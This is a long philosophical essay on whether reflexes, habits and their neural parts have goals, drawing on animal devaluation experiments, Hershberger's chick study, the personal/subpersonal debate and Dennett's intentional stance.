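A second test makes the outcome independent of the action. In the usual procedure, described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, an animal learns to press for food, and the experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not it presses. The animal presses less, even though the food is as good as ever. The planner in the example would do the same, because pressing and not pressing both score 1 if a pellet is certain to arrive either way.

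On its own, this test is less decisive than devaluation, because the animal keeps receiving rewards while the link is broken. A system with stored values could gradually learn a high value for whatever else it was doing when the free pellets arrived, and so press less.

### Finding out what the food is worth

The planner in the example learns at once that the pellet is now worth 0, but real rats may not. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then fell ill once. Only the rats that tasted the solution again before the test pressed less. The others apparently hadn't yet found out that they no longer liked it. Hunger works similarly. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (Dickinson, Balleine and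 colleagues) confirmed that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on unrewarded pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry.

However, Robert Rescorla found that after a single illness, rats could perform an action less often without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depends on how closely the food follows the action. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sugar solution, or to do so in the opposite order. They injected half the rats with lithium chloride to make them ill straight after a session with the solution, and the other half six hours later, when illness has little effect on how much rats like the solution. The next day, in a test without sugar, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the other group, but the first action about as much. In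 another experiment, rats did perform the first action less after tasting the solution again. Balleine and colleagues concluded that only the earlier action depends on what the rat has learned about the food's worth, while a more direct response to the prospect of food influences the last one.

These findings complicate the test, because a rat that keeps pressing may be acting for an outcome it wrongly expects to enjoy, just as a man who shoots at a hologram may have a goal and a false belief. To show that pressing no longer depends on the outcome, experimenters must also show that the rat has learned the food's new value.

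### Chicks that chased their food away

Wayne Hershberger, a psychologist sympathetic to Powers's control theory, changed the relation between action and outcome more drastically in *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986). He put 40 hungry young chicks, one at a time, in a long, narrow alley with a familiar food cup. When a chick moved, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. The cup moved half as far as the chick for 20 of them and twice as far for the other 20.

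Suppose the gap between a chick and the cup is g, the chick walks a distance s towards the cup, and the cup moves k times as far. The new gap is

g − s + ks = g + (k − 1)s

If k is ½, the gap shrinks by half a centimetre for every centimetre the chick walks toward the cup, so the chick only has to walk further than usual. If k is 2, the gap grows by a centimetre for every centimetre the chick walks toward the cup. But the formula also allows a negative s, which means walking away from the cup. If the chick starts 7.6 centimetres from the cup and walks 7.6 centimetres away from it, the cup catches up with it.

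The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food on each trial. In each condition, half the chicks saw only the cup move, and the rest saw everything move with it. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the two groups succeeded on 99% and 94% of trials respectively. When it moved twice as far, they succeeded on 35% and 22%. Weak legs or lack of appetite did not cause the failures, since some of these chicks ran so fast that they slipped and fell. Once Hershberger turned the motor off, all the groups reached the cup on at least 96% of trials.

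Hershberger took this as support for Powers. A chick normally moves towards what it wants to see close up, and this negative feedback reduces the gap. Doubling the cup's movement turns the feedback positive, so each attempt to correct the error increases it. The same thing would happen if a thermostat were wired to a cooler instead of a heater. The colder the room became, the longer the thermostat would run the cooler.

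The chicks do badly on the instrumental criterion. They had up to a hundred trials to learn that chasing the cup didn't work. But when only the cup moved, nine of the ten chicks learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them, and at some point succeeded four times in a row from the furthest starting position, 53 centimetres away. Later they began to turn towards the cup too early, and then they chased it away again.

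One chick in the hardest condition found a better method: it moved sideways with its head up, apparently watching another piece of tape above the cup, and lowered its head only when the tape was in front of it. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. When it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the others. Seeing the food seems to have set off a pursuit that the chick's experience of the alley couldn't easily prevent.

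The other chicks may still have had a goal. Okasha, among others, considers the instrumental criterion too strict. He thinks an animal could act on something like a desire and a belief without being able to learn how its rewards depend on its actions. The chicks could be an example if they wanted the food and could tell where it was but couldn't learn an unnatural way of reaching it. Hershberger didn't test whether they would still have chased the cup after its food had made them ill.

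### How an action becomes a habit

Christopher Adams found that the effect of devaluation depends on the amount of prior training. Moderately trained rats press the lever less for a food they no longer want, but extensively trained rats often press as much as control rats, even though they would refuse the food if offered it. Their pressing has become a habit, a learned response that persists after its outcome has lost its value. The usual explanation is that the lever and the box now trigger the press directly, as Thorndike's theory would predict.

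But the amount of training doesn't reliably predict whether a habit will form. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that devaluation had no effect on rats' pressing after two or eight sessions, reduced it after 16, and again had no effect after 31. The insensitivity after two or eight sessions can't be due to long practice. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* found that rats working for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, though individual rats varied.

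Dickinson proposed that habits form mainly when an animal experiences little correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. A well-trained rat presses the lever and collects pellets at steady rates, so it no longer sees what happens when it presses less. He cited evidence that even a little training can produce a habit if the correlation is low from the start.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) emphasises the role of predictable rewards in forming habits. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press a lever only while a 30-second tone was playing. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 pairings of a press with a pellet, whereas rats that can press throughout a session may form a habit after about 360 pairings. The reason seemed to be that only half of the tones had brought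 a pellet. When every tone brought at least one, and the total number of pellets was the same, rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward no longer surprises them. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed a habit whether or not the reward was certain.

Small changes can also reverse a habit. In Bouton's laboratory, a habitual response became sensitive to devaluation again after a single session with a different kind of pellet, after half an hour of eating an unfamiliar, irrelevant pellet just before the test, or after a change of surroundings. Bouton concludes that a habit suppresses what the animal knows about the outcome but doesn't erase it.

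Damage to different parts of the brain can remove goal-directed control and leave habit, or the reverse. As a rat practises a response, control seems to shift from the prelimbic cortex and dorsomedial striatum to the infralimbic cortex and dorsolateral striatum. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex keep pressing for a devalued food even after little training. If experimenters suppress the circuits that support habits, rats with long training press less for a devalued food, as if they had never formed the habit.

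Work by Bouton and his colleagues suggests that this division is too simple. Switching off the prelimbic cortex with drugs reduced a moderately trained response, and switching off the infralimbic cortex reduced an extensively trained one. But devaluation reduced both responses, so both were goal-directed. Bouton therefore suspects that the infralimbic cortex matters for any long-practised behaviour, whether or not it is a habit.

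### Attempts to create habits in people

People do some things out of habit, but researchers have found it difficult to produce a habit in the laboratory by having someone repeat an action. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported doing so with 31 people, who pressed keys for two snacks and then ate as much of one snack as they wanted. Those who had trained for three days were less sensitive to this devaluation than those who had trained for one day.

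de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures, two of them in attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. In one of the other three, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. A white rectangle on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the left pedal would prevent, and the same arrangement applied on the right. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the equipment, told the students that it would receive no more shocks, and watched whether they still pressed that pedal. Extended practice didn't produce stronger habits in this experiment or in the other four.

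Small samples are not an obvious explanation. De Wit and colleagues calculated from Tricomi's result that 16 people would be enough to detect the effect, and they aimed for at least 24 in each group. But they acknowledged that the calculation was a poor guide for tasks very different from Tricomi's.

Bouton suggests instead that the training may have created habits, which something in the procedure then turned back into goal-directed actions. In the shock experiment, removing an electrode and announcing that one wrist is now safe seems likely to make people think about what they are doing, so if Bouton is right, the test may remove the habit it is meant to detect.

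Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers can also make the opposite error, mistaking goal-directed actions for habits, when the devaluation is inadequate. Someone who has eaten a lot of crisps but would still enjoy a few more has a reason to keep pressing for them. Researchers therefore need to check that the outcome has lost its value, in people as in rats.

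*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect of extensive training as repeatedly replicated in both animals and people. For people, that seems too confident after five failures to find the effect. Patients with compulsive disorders often go on responding for a devalued outcome. De Wit and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect weak planning than strong habits, since the test may not detect the strength of habits in people. Continued responding doesn't by itself show which is responsible, because either can produce it.

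### The same press, with and without a goal

Dickinson concluded that the same activity can be either a goal-directed action or a habit, depending on the animal's training. In one experiment that Bouton describes, the difference depended on where the animal was. Rats received a little training in one box and then much more in another, and the experimenters devalued the pellets in both. The rats then pressed the lever less in the first box, but in the second they pressed it as if the pellets were still good.

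On Dickinson and Balleine's definition, behaviour isn't goal-directed just because a whole organism produces it. In both boxes a whole rat presses a lever, and we can describe both presses in the same amount of detail, but only one of them meets the definition. Goals might still belong only to whole organisms, since the experiment didn't test whether a part of a rat could meet the definition.

By this definition, the knee jerk has no goal because the leg kicks whether or not the patient wants it to, and nothing in the circuit has learned what kicking causes. This is a better reason than the fact that a reflex is only a part of the body. The blue-shooting robot has no goal either, because its program contains no value for an experimenter to change. But the second robot, which shoots because it predicts that this will leave less blue, would stop as soon as someone edited its utility function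 so that blue no longer counted as bad.

A thermostat seems to pass the goal criterion, because if we turn down the dial, it stops heating at once, without having to learn that heating has become pointless. But it clearly fails the instrumental criterion, because it can't respond to a change in what its action does. If the heater breaks, the thermostat will keep calling for heat for as long as the room is cold.

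Someone who thinks goals belong to the whole organism might reply that even a habit serves the animal's goals. The rat learned to press because it wanted food, and pressing usually brings food. Pressing automatically also leaves the rat's attention free for other things. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, gives the example of stopping at a red light, which is a real decision for a learner but later becomes automatic. If an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on, the driver has to decide again. On this view, the habit is part of a journey the driver wants to make, and the driver can override it when necessary.

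This is a fair description of many habits, but it doesn't show that the habitual response is itself goal-directed. Castelfranchi counts effects that reinforce a behaviour among its functions, so pressing has a function in this sense, because the pellets reinforced it. But once the rat dislikes the pellets, pressing for them serves none of the rat's current goals. Similarly, a standing order at a bank may go on paying for a magazine that the customer no longer reads. The customer's earlier wish explains why the payments exist, but losing that wish doesn't stop them. Crediting the habit with the rat's old goal would be a form of designer-mechanism confusion, with the rat's past as the designer.

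A habit may still involve an expectation. Castelfranchi describes mechanisms in which a situation triggers both an action and an expectation of its result. The connection grows stronger if the result arrives, and the mechanism registers a failure if it doesn't. But the situation selects the action, and the expected result only affects how likely the action is to be repeated. A rat that presses a lever out of habit and then looks in the food tray may therefore expect a pellet without pressing in order to get one.

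The reply works best when the habit is a small part of something that the animal is doing for a reason. Even then, the habit may not serve the animal's goal. Bouton recalls driving towards his laboratory one day before realising that it was Sunday and that he had meant to go to the grocery store. He had a goal throughout the journey, but it didn't determine where he drove until he noticed the mistake.

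## Whether a person's goals belong to the person's parts

Someone who drives to work by mistake may say afterwards that part of them wanted to go there. Several philosophers think that we shouldn't take the remark literally. In their view a person can want something, and perhaps a rat can too, but no part of a person or a rat can. If they are right, there is a short argument against crediting reflexes with goals:

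1. Something has a goal only if its beliefs and its reasons help to explain what it does.
2. Only a whole organism has beliefs and acts for reasons.
3. A reflex is not a whole organism, and neither is a flow of neurotransmitters from one nerve cell to the next.
4. So neither reflexes nor flows of neurotransmitters have goals.

This whole-organism argument is a reconstruction. Its premises come from philosophers who wrote mostly about pain, belief and the brain, and mentioned reflexes only in passing.

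According to premise 1, goals don't explain behaviour by themselves. A woman who boards a bus because she wants to go to Westminster must also think the bus goes there, and she would have taken a different bus if she had thought otherwise. The premise is false if "goal" means only an endpoint or a controlled variable, since a thermostat controls a temperature without believing anything. The argument is therefore about represented goals. Its conclusion follows from its premises, so anyone who thinks the withdrawal reflex has a represented goal must reject at least one of them.

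### Dennett on pain

The terms used in this debate come from Daniel Dennett's 1969 book *Content and Consciousness*. He distinguished personal explanations, which are about people, their sensations and their activities, from subpersonal ones, which are about brains and events in the nervous system. Hornsby's *Personal and sub-personal* (2000) defends the distinction as she finds it in that book.

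Dennett's example was pain. Suppose a woman snatches her hand from a stove, and we say that she was in pain, knew where it hurt, and reacted because of this. Dennett held that we have then said all we can in the vocabulary we use for people. If we go on to ask about her nerves, we are no longer talking about her pain. She has to pull her hand away because the pain is hard to bear, whereas the muscle has to contract because of physical laws. As Hornsby reads him, Dennett wanted to show that knowing these laws doesn't help us understand why pain compels us.

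He traced the idea to Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Both thought that philosophers tend to take a question about a person and look for the answer in some inner machinery, when the explanation has already come to an end. If somebody asks how a woman moves her hand when she wants to, the right answer may be that she just can. Ryle and Wittgenstein did not object to physiology, but they thought that some facts about people don't become any clearer when we examine the machinery inside them.

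The two kinds of explanation are not completely independent, however. The timing of the withdrawal reflex suggests that "because it hurt" may not explain why the woman's hand began to move, and we could have learned this only from evidence about nerves and muscles. Hornsby could answer that the beginning of the movement was then not the woman's action, so she had no reason for it. That seems correct, but it means that physiology can help us decide whether a movement calls for a personal explanation, even if it can't provide one.

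Pain is also an awkward example for anyone using Dennett's distinction in the whole-organism argument. We can say that the woman pulled away because it hurt without adding that she believed pulling away would stop the pain. This explanation is about the whole person, but it doesn't obviously mention a goal.

### Two ways to read the distinction

Hornsby thinks that personal and subpersonal explanations answer different questions. A personal explanation shows why someone acted by showing that the act made sense given what she wanted and believed. A subpersonal explanation describes what in her brain and nerves enables her to do such things. The physiologist Gerald Loeb compared people and their neurons to a gas and its molecules. On Hornsby's view the comparison fails, because the motion of the molecules provides another explanation of what the gas laws explain, whereas nothing about a person's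 nerves provides another explanation of why she acted as she did.

Hornsby begins her argument with Descartes, who thought that the soul moves the body by moving the pineal gland. She argues that the soul must be trying to move the hand, not the gland, since people can move their hands without concerning themselves with glands. But the soul can move only the gland directly. To move the hand on purpose by means of the gland, it would have to know how the gland affects the hand, which it doesn't. Hornsby then replaces the soul with a piece of the brain, which is also some distance from the hand and also doesn't know how to move it. She concludes that we find someone moving a hand on purpose only when we consider the person.

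This is a good argument against treating a part of the brain as a small person who does what the whole person does, but it is weaker against more modest claims. A thermostat uses a heater to warm a room without knowing how heaters work, and a spinal circuit may move a hand without knowing anything about muscles. The argument leaves open whether a part could have a goal by doing something simpler than acting on purpose.

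Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, thinks Dennett's distinction was important for almost the opposite reason, because it made room for explanations that are psychological even though they are about a person's parts. She uses the example of a broken window. We explain why it broke when it did by saying that someone threw a stone, and why it shattered in a particular way by describing the molecular structure of glass. Everyday explanations of behaviour are like the explanation about the stone, because they cite what somebody wanted and believed beforehand, while subpersonal explanations are like the one about the glass, because they explain an ability by the parts that make it possible.

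In the early 1960s, psychologists began to explain people's abilities by dividing them into simpler ones and assigning each to a part. Working memory, which people use to do mental arithmetic or follow directions, is a well-known case. In the model that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974, one component stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates these two and selects what is relevant. People rehearse and select, but the model assigns these activities to components, and its description of them does not include nerve cells.

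One worry is that such a model explains a person by putting smaller people inside. Saying that someone remembers a number because a part of him remembers it explains nothing. Drayson credits the psychologist Fred Attneave with the solution, which is that each part must be able to do less than the whole. Dennett later gave the example of a researcher who wants a computer to understand questions in English. She might divide the task into recognising questions, telling subjects from predicates and ignoring irrelevant readings, and then divide each of these again until the remaining tasks are obviously mechanical and she no longer needs words like "recognise" to describe them.

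On this reading, premise 2 is too strong, because parts can have simpler psychological abilities that help to explain the person's. But Drayson allows that someone can offer subpersonal explanations without thinking that any part really believes or wants anything. The philosopher John Bickle, for example, uses psychological descriptions of parts only as a guide to where to look in the brain, and discards them once he has found the neural mechanism.

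Drayson's account also gives little support for attributing a goal to the knee jerk. Reflexes are close to the level where the division into simpler abilities stops, and she lists them among the physiological features that cells and neurotransmitters might explain. Once we have described the spindles, the synapse and the motor neurons, saying that some part wants the muscle to be shorter explains nothing further. A frog's spinal cord is a better candidate for a psychological description, since it has to take account of where both legs are before it can aim a wipe.

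Some philosophers go further and identify a person's beliefs and desires with states of the person's parts. Jerry Fodor held that to want something is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation. If he was right, a woman's desire to avoid a burn involves a representation in some region of her brain. Concluding that the region itself wants to avoid a burn would confuse a part with the whole. Similarly, a company's debt may appear as an entry in its accountant's files, but the accountant doesn't owe the money.

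The reverse mistake is to attribute the goals of a person's parts to the person. Stephen Stich observed in 1978 that many of the inner states in psychological theories don't correspond to anything a person believes or wants. The early stages of vision convert information about light intensity into information about edges, but people have no beliefs about the mathematics involved and can't use it in their reasoning. Something similar is presumably true of the value that the brain sets for a stretch reflex. A waiter wants to keep his tray level, not to make his muscle spindles fire at a certain rate, although his nervous system may be holding their firing near that rate.

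### Does "the reflex is trying" mix two levels?

Hornsby thinks Dennett has since abandoned his own distinction, partly because he came to describe people as organisations of subsystems and partly because he was willing to treat even thermostats as rational agents. Drayson disagrees. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, partly agrees with both. In 1969 Dennett firmly rejected attributing beliefs and inferences to subsystems, but by 1978 he fully accepted it, so he did change his mind about a person's parts. But Dänzer doubts that Dennett changed what he meant by "personal" and "subpersonal", because Dennett never said he had.

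Dänzer proposes a definition that people on both sides could accept. He objects that Drayson's version leaves out clear cases of subpersonal explanation. For example, some psychologists explain how a listener works out what a speaker meant by describing processes in specialised systems, each leading to the next. Like the story of the stone, this explanation cites earlier events, but it is plainly about the listener's parts. We also can't tell which kind of claim a sentence makes by checking whether its subject is a person. "Paul is in a certain neural state" has a person as its subject, but it belongs with the claims about his brain.

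Dänzer defines a claim as personal if it is transparently about someone's mental events or intentional actions, and subpersonal if it is transparently about someone's parts or internal organisation. A claim is transparently about something if this is obvious to anyone who fully understands the claim. He needs this condition because some philosophers think that claims about beliefs turn out on analysis to be claims about internal organisation. Even if they are right, this isn't obvious, so it doesn't make claims about beliefs subpersonal.

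In the stove example, "She pulled her hand away because it hurt" is a personal claim, while "pain fibres excited interneurons in her spinal cord" is subpersonal. "The reflex is trying to protect her hand" uses "trying", a word for something people do. But if "the reflex" means the circuit, the sentence is about one of her parts, so it is subpersonal too.

This is a problem for anyone who dismisses the sentence as a confusion of levels. The sentence may well be false, but saying that a part is "trying" to do something doesn't by itself mix two levels. Someone who thinks that parts can't try to do anything has to argue for that separately. Dänzer's definition is deliberately neutral on whether they can, so it neither supports premise 2 nor counts against it.

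### Bennett and Hacker's objection

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker tried to supply the missing argument in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They held that psychological words apply to the whole living animal and make no sense when applied to its brain. Philosophers call the supposed mistake the mereological fallacy, from the Greek for "part". Bennett and Hacker followed Wittgenstein, who wrote that only a human being, or something that behaves like one, can see, be blind, or be conscious or unconscious.

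Drayson's later survey, *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, illustrates Bennett and Hacker's charge with water, which is wet although its hydrogen and oxygen atoms are not. But some properties belong to the parts as well as the whole. A gas has mass, for example, and so do its molecules. Bennett and Hacker therefore need a reason to think that trying belongs only to the whole person.

Taken strictly, their view also conflicts with the conclusion of the whole-organism argument. They say it makes no sense to ascribe psychological predicates *or their negations* to the brain. If the same goes for reflexes, "the reflex has no goal" is as senseless as "the reflex has a goal". They would presumably say that a reflex isn't the kind of thing that can have or lack goals, just as a number is neither awake nor asleep.

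Dennett replied in 2007 that parts of our brains do things strikingly like guessing, deciding and jumping to conclusions. He thought the resemblance was close enough to justify extending the ordinary words to them. Wittgenstein's own remark is consistent with this, because it allows us to apply the words to anything that behaves like a human being. On Dennett's view, we have to find out what a part does before we can say whether a psychological word fits it.

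Bennett and Hacker would reject "the reflex is trying to protect the hand" without looking at any experiment, because in their view a person can try to do things but a nerve pathway can't. They could still allow that the reflex protects the hand, as an oven glove does, because "protect" isn't a psychological word.

Dennett would ask how much the reflex behaves like someone who is trying. A person who is trying to protect her hand notices when a movement hasn't worked, makes a different one, and stops once the hand is safe. The arm's withdrawal reflex, which hardly changed with joint angle or practice, does little of this. The frog that wipes with its other foot resembles her much more. Dennett and his critics should therefore agree about the arm's reflex, but only Dennett would have to reconsider if somebody discovered a more flexible withdrawal reflex.

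The sentence also breaks Attneave's rule, because it gives the reflex the same aim we would attribute to the person. "The circuit responds to signs of damage by bending the arm" gives the circuit a simpler job and describes its behavior in more detail.

A weakness of Dennett's reply is that he doesn't say how much resemblance is enough. Bennett and Hacker can also object that a stretched word no longer has its old meaning. A part of the brain might "decide" in the new sense while only people decide in the old sense, and premise 2 would then survive. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't make the dispute purely verbal. Dennett thinks the simple deciding of many parts adds up to the full deciding of a person. If he is right, the stretched words are more than figures of speech, because they describe similarities that explain how people can decide.

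### Persons, animals and their parts

Premise 2 is about organisms, whereas Hornsby's argument is about persons. She seems to assume that we don't explain other animals' behaviour by their needs, desires, intentions and beliefs the way we explain people's. If premise 2 said that only persons have beliefs and reasons, a rat that stops pressing a lever because its food has become worthless would have no goal either, which is hard to reconcile with the devaluation experiments.

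Hurley's *Making sense of animals* extends Dennett's distinction to animals, with an animal level and a subanimal level. She argues that animals can have reasons of their own without having general concepts. A person who understands something can usually apply it to new subjects and draw conclusions that have little to do with their present needs. An animal's reasons may apply only in one setting, such as a social one, so it has what Hurley calls "islands of practical rationality".

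She looks for two things before crediting an animal with reasons. First, its actions must depend on both what it perceives and what it is after, so that the same perception doesn't always produce the same response. Second, it must be able to make mistakes, such as choosing a poor means to its end.

Her example of behaviour without a reason is an animal that has learned to salivate in the place where food normally arrives. It doesn't salivate in order to get food, since it keeps salivating even when this causes the experimenter to withhold the food. Animals can also keep going to the place where food arrives when doing so causes the food to be withheld, although rats go there less once the food has been paired with nausea. So a whole animal can do something without doing it for a reason, as a rat does when it acts from habit.

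It may not be necessary either. Hurley allows that a self-deceived agent may divide into subsystems, some unconscious, that still belong to the personal level because the demand for consistency applies to them. A part that met her two conditions could then have reasons, so she doesn't have to accept premise 2. But she would not extend this to just any mechanism in the brain, because she holds that purely causal descriptions of mechanisms have nothing to do with reasons.

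The withdrawal reflex meets neither condition. The spinal frog comes closer, since it can remove acid in more than one way. But as far as the experiments show, acid on its thigh makes it wipe regardless of what else it might need, and it has no second goal that would give it a reason to leave the acid alone. A person holding a hot dish does have a second goal if she doesn't want to drop it.

### Whether a reflex is a part at all

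Psychologists questioned something very close to premise 3 long before Dennett, though it looks like the safest of the premises. In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), Dewey used the example of a child who reaches for a candle, burns his fingers and pulls them back. Dong and Chen (2022) note in *Deweyan Reflex Arc* that cognitive scientists still often use Dewey's article.

In the usual account, the light makes the child reach for the candle, and then the burn makes him withdraw his hand. Dewey objected that the sequence begins with the child looking, which already involves movements of his eyes and head, rather than with a sensation of light. His sight continues to guide his hand as he reaches, and the burn changes what he sees, because a candle now looks like something that hurts. Dewey therefore preferred the term "circuit" to "arc". He added that the same noise is a different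 experience for someone reading a book, someone hunting, and someone keeping watch alone on a dark night.

In Dewey's view, a reflex is physically a continuous redistribution of motion, like the burning of a log, and nothing physical marks one event as a stimulus and another as a response. When someone pulls away from heat, we call the heat a stimulus and the withdrawal a response because of the parts they play in reaching or maintaining an end. If Dewey is right, describing a reflex as merely a stimulus and a response can't show that it has nothing to do with ends.

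But this doesn't give the reflex a represented goal. Dewey says that the same description fits a plant producing seed, the circulation of the blood, and a machine that cuts and binds corn. Ends of this kind don't require beliefs, so counting them as goals would mean giving up premise 1. The harvesting machine's end is also plausibly the farmer's rather than its own. And Dewey was mainly interested in how a child's experience changes, not in the circuit in the spinal cord.

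The psychologist Jacob Robert Kantor rejected premise 3 more directly in *The Psychology of Reflex Action* (1922). He argued that an organism can act only as a whole, and that when we pull a hand away from a hot object we react as complete organisms. He cited Charles Sherrington, the leading physiologist of reflexes, who had called the simple reflex "a convenient if not a probable fiction".

For Kantor, then, a reflex is something a person does, not one of the person's parts. This suggests another reason to object to "the reflex is trying to protect the hand", since acts don't try to do things. If a woman walks to the shops to buy bread, the goal of buying bread is hers, not her walk's. Similarly, the sensible question about a reflex is whether the person was trying to protect her hand when she withdrew it.

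Kantor would answer no. Before a more complex act, an organism makes preparatory responses that adapt the act to the situation. A reflex is a single immediate response with no preparatory stage, so it involves no foresight of its result, and he called it absolutely unintelligent. He did attribute cognition to reflexes, but only in the sense that different objects produce different responses, as when a hot object sets off a reflex and a warm one doesn't. By that standard, a thermostat would have cognition too. So although Kantor denies that reflexes are mere parts, his account still gives us a reason to deny that they have represented goals.

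The isolated reflex may be an abstraction, since even the knee jerk varies with what the rest of the person is doing, but abstractions can be accurate. The heart pumps the blood, even though it couldn't beat for long without the lungs. The mice with severed spinal cords still withdrew their paws.

Kantor's reply to experiments of this kind was that an animal without a brain is a truncated organism that still acts as a whole within its reduced powers, rather than a part acting on its own. He said that the animals Pflüger, Goltz and Lewes had quarrelled over supported his view.

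In an intact frog the spinal cord is only a part, so premise 2 rules out its having beliefs or reasons. If Kantor was right about the frog, the cord controls a whole organism once an experimenter has destroyed the brain, and the premise no longer rules anything out. This is strange, because the operation has only taken abilities away. A defender could answer that being a whole organism is necessary for having goals but not sufficient, and that the brainless frog has no goals because it has no beliefs. But if the cord's activity doesn't amount to having beliefs after the operation, it presumably didn't before. Premise 1 would then have been enough to deny the cord a goal, whether or not it was part of something larger.

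## Taking the intentional stance at several levels

The brainless frog was a problem for the whole-organism argument because that argument depends on what sort of thing a spinal cord is. Dennett's work on the intentional stance suggests setting this question aside and asking how well we can predict something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can try this on a person, a frog's spinal cord or a single cell, and see whether it improves our predictions.

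### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses the example of a chess-playing computer to describe three strategies, or "stances", that an opponent could use to predict the computer's next move.

To take the physical stance, the opponent would start from the physical state of the machine's components and use the laws of nature to follow the currents through them until the machine printed a move. In principle this works for every move, and the physical stance is the only one that predicts breakdowns. But a computer has far too many components for anyone to follow them all. People mostly use the physical stance for simple faults, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

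To take the design stance, the opponent needs to know the computer's design, including its program, but not its physical state. The opponent predicts the computer's moves by working through the program's instructions and assuming that every part does its job. The parts can be large ones that generate strategies, smaller ones that multiply numbers, or single switches. These predictions fail if something breaks, because the program contains no information about faults such as a burnt-out transistor.

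To take the intentional stance, the opponent needs to know even less about the machine. He assumes that it has goals, such as capturing pieces and reaching checkmate, that it has information about the rules and the position, and that it will choose the most rational move. If its queen is under attack and can escape safely, he expects it to move the queen. This prediction can fail even when nothing in the machine is broken. Suppose a programmer's mistake makes the computer overlook attacks by knights. Someone who had read the program could predict that it would leave its queen in danger, but someone who assumed it was rational could not. The stance also gives no clear prediction when several moves are equally good, or when the computer is a better player than the person predicting its moves.

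By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent who refused to treat such a machine as rational would probably lose. The same person might take the intentional stance while playing the computer, the design stance while improving it and the physical stance while repairing it.

The three stances differ in what they assume about a system, not in the size of the system. A physiologist takes the design stance towards a reflex when she assumes that the spindles and nerves are working and predicts that the quadriceps will contract. Someone takes the intentional stance towards a whole animal when they expect a mouse to avoid the hole where a cat is waiting and go to the one with cheese.

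### When a pattern is real

A description can be useful for prediction without being true. In the later paper *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to explain when such a description captures something real.

He started with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones. One way to send somebody the picture is to give the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is a choice between two options). It is shorter to send the rule and add a list of any dots that break it. Suppose the rule takes 100 bits. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot, because they can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. With n exceptions, the length of the message in bits is

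100 + 10n

With 9 exceptions it takes 190 bits, and with 80 it takes 900, so the rule no longer saves anything. A better code could allow for more exceptions. But if every dot has an even chance of being the wrong colour, no code will be shorter on average than a list of all the dots.

Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. The description can leave out exceptions to the pattern if we can accept some errors. For example, physicists and engineers often use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's because it is easier and usually accurate enough.

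Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and all other cells turn off or stay off. That rule is enough to predict everything that happens on the grid. But people who watch it soon notice "gliders", groups of five cells that seem to travel diagonally, although no cell ever moves. Somebody could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and similar patterns, using about ten trillion cells. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out which move would be best. The second method is riskier, since the program might play badly or stray cells might damage the machine, but it takes far less work.

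He thought the intentional stance saves just as much effort with people. We can easily predict that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him, but we would have no hope of predicting this by tracing the light into his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

### What the stance adds to the design

We can assess talk of goals at any level by taking the best description of how something is designed and seeing what more we can predict by adding that it has a goal.

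The design stance predicts the knee jerk with one short rule, that a muscle contracts when something stretches it. We could say instead that the circuit wants the muscle to return to its earlier length, believes that the muscle is now too long, and expects a contraction to shorten it. This description is longer and predicts nothing more, and if we take it seriously, its predictions are worse. A rational agent with that goal and enough information would ignore a hammer tap that will be over before the leg can move, and would try something else if the doctor held the shin still. At most, the supposed goal is a reminder of what the reflex is for, which the design stance already includes because it describes parts by their functions.

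A woman whose cooker has a fault that keeps one ring hot pulls her hand away when she touches it, wears oven gloves when she cooks, and calls a repairman. She uses different muscles each time and responds to different things she feels, sees or remembers, but a single short description covers all three actions: she wants to avoid burns and thinks the ring is hot. It also lets us predict things she hasn't done yet, such as warning a guest. If she learns that the ring has gone cold, we expect her to leave the gloves in the drawer and stop warning people. With only a list of rules connecting situations with movements, we would have to correct each rule separately.

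The first item needs a qualification, because the spinal part of the withdrawal doesn't depend on what she believes. The reflex usually fits the pattern of avoiding burns, but it would also fire when she badly wanted to keep hold of a hot dish. To someone predicting what she will do, this would be an exception, like a dot of the wrong colour. To predict it, we have to take the design stance towards the circuit in her arm and spinal cord.

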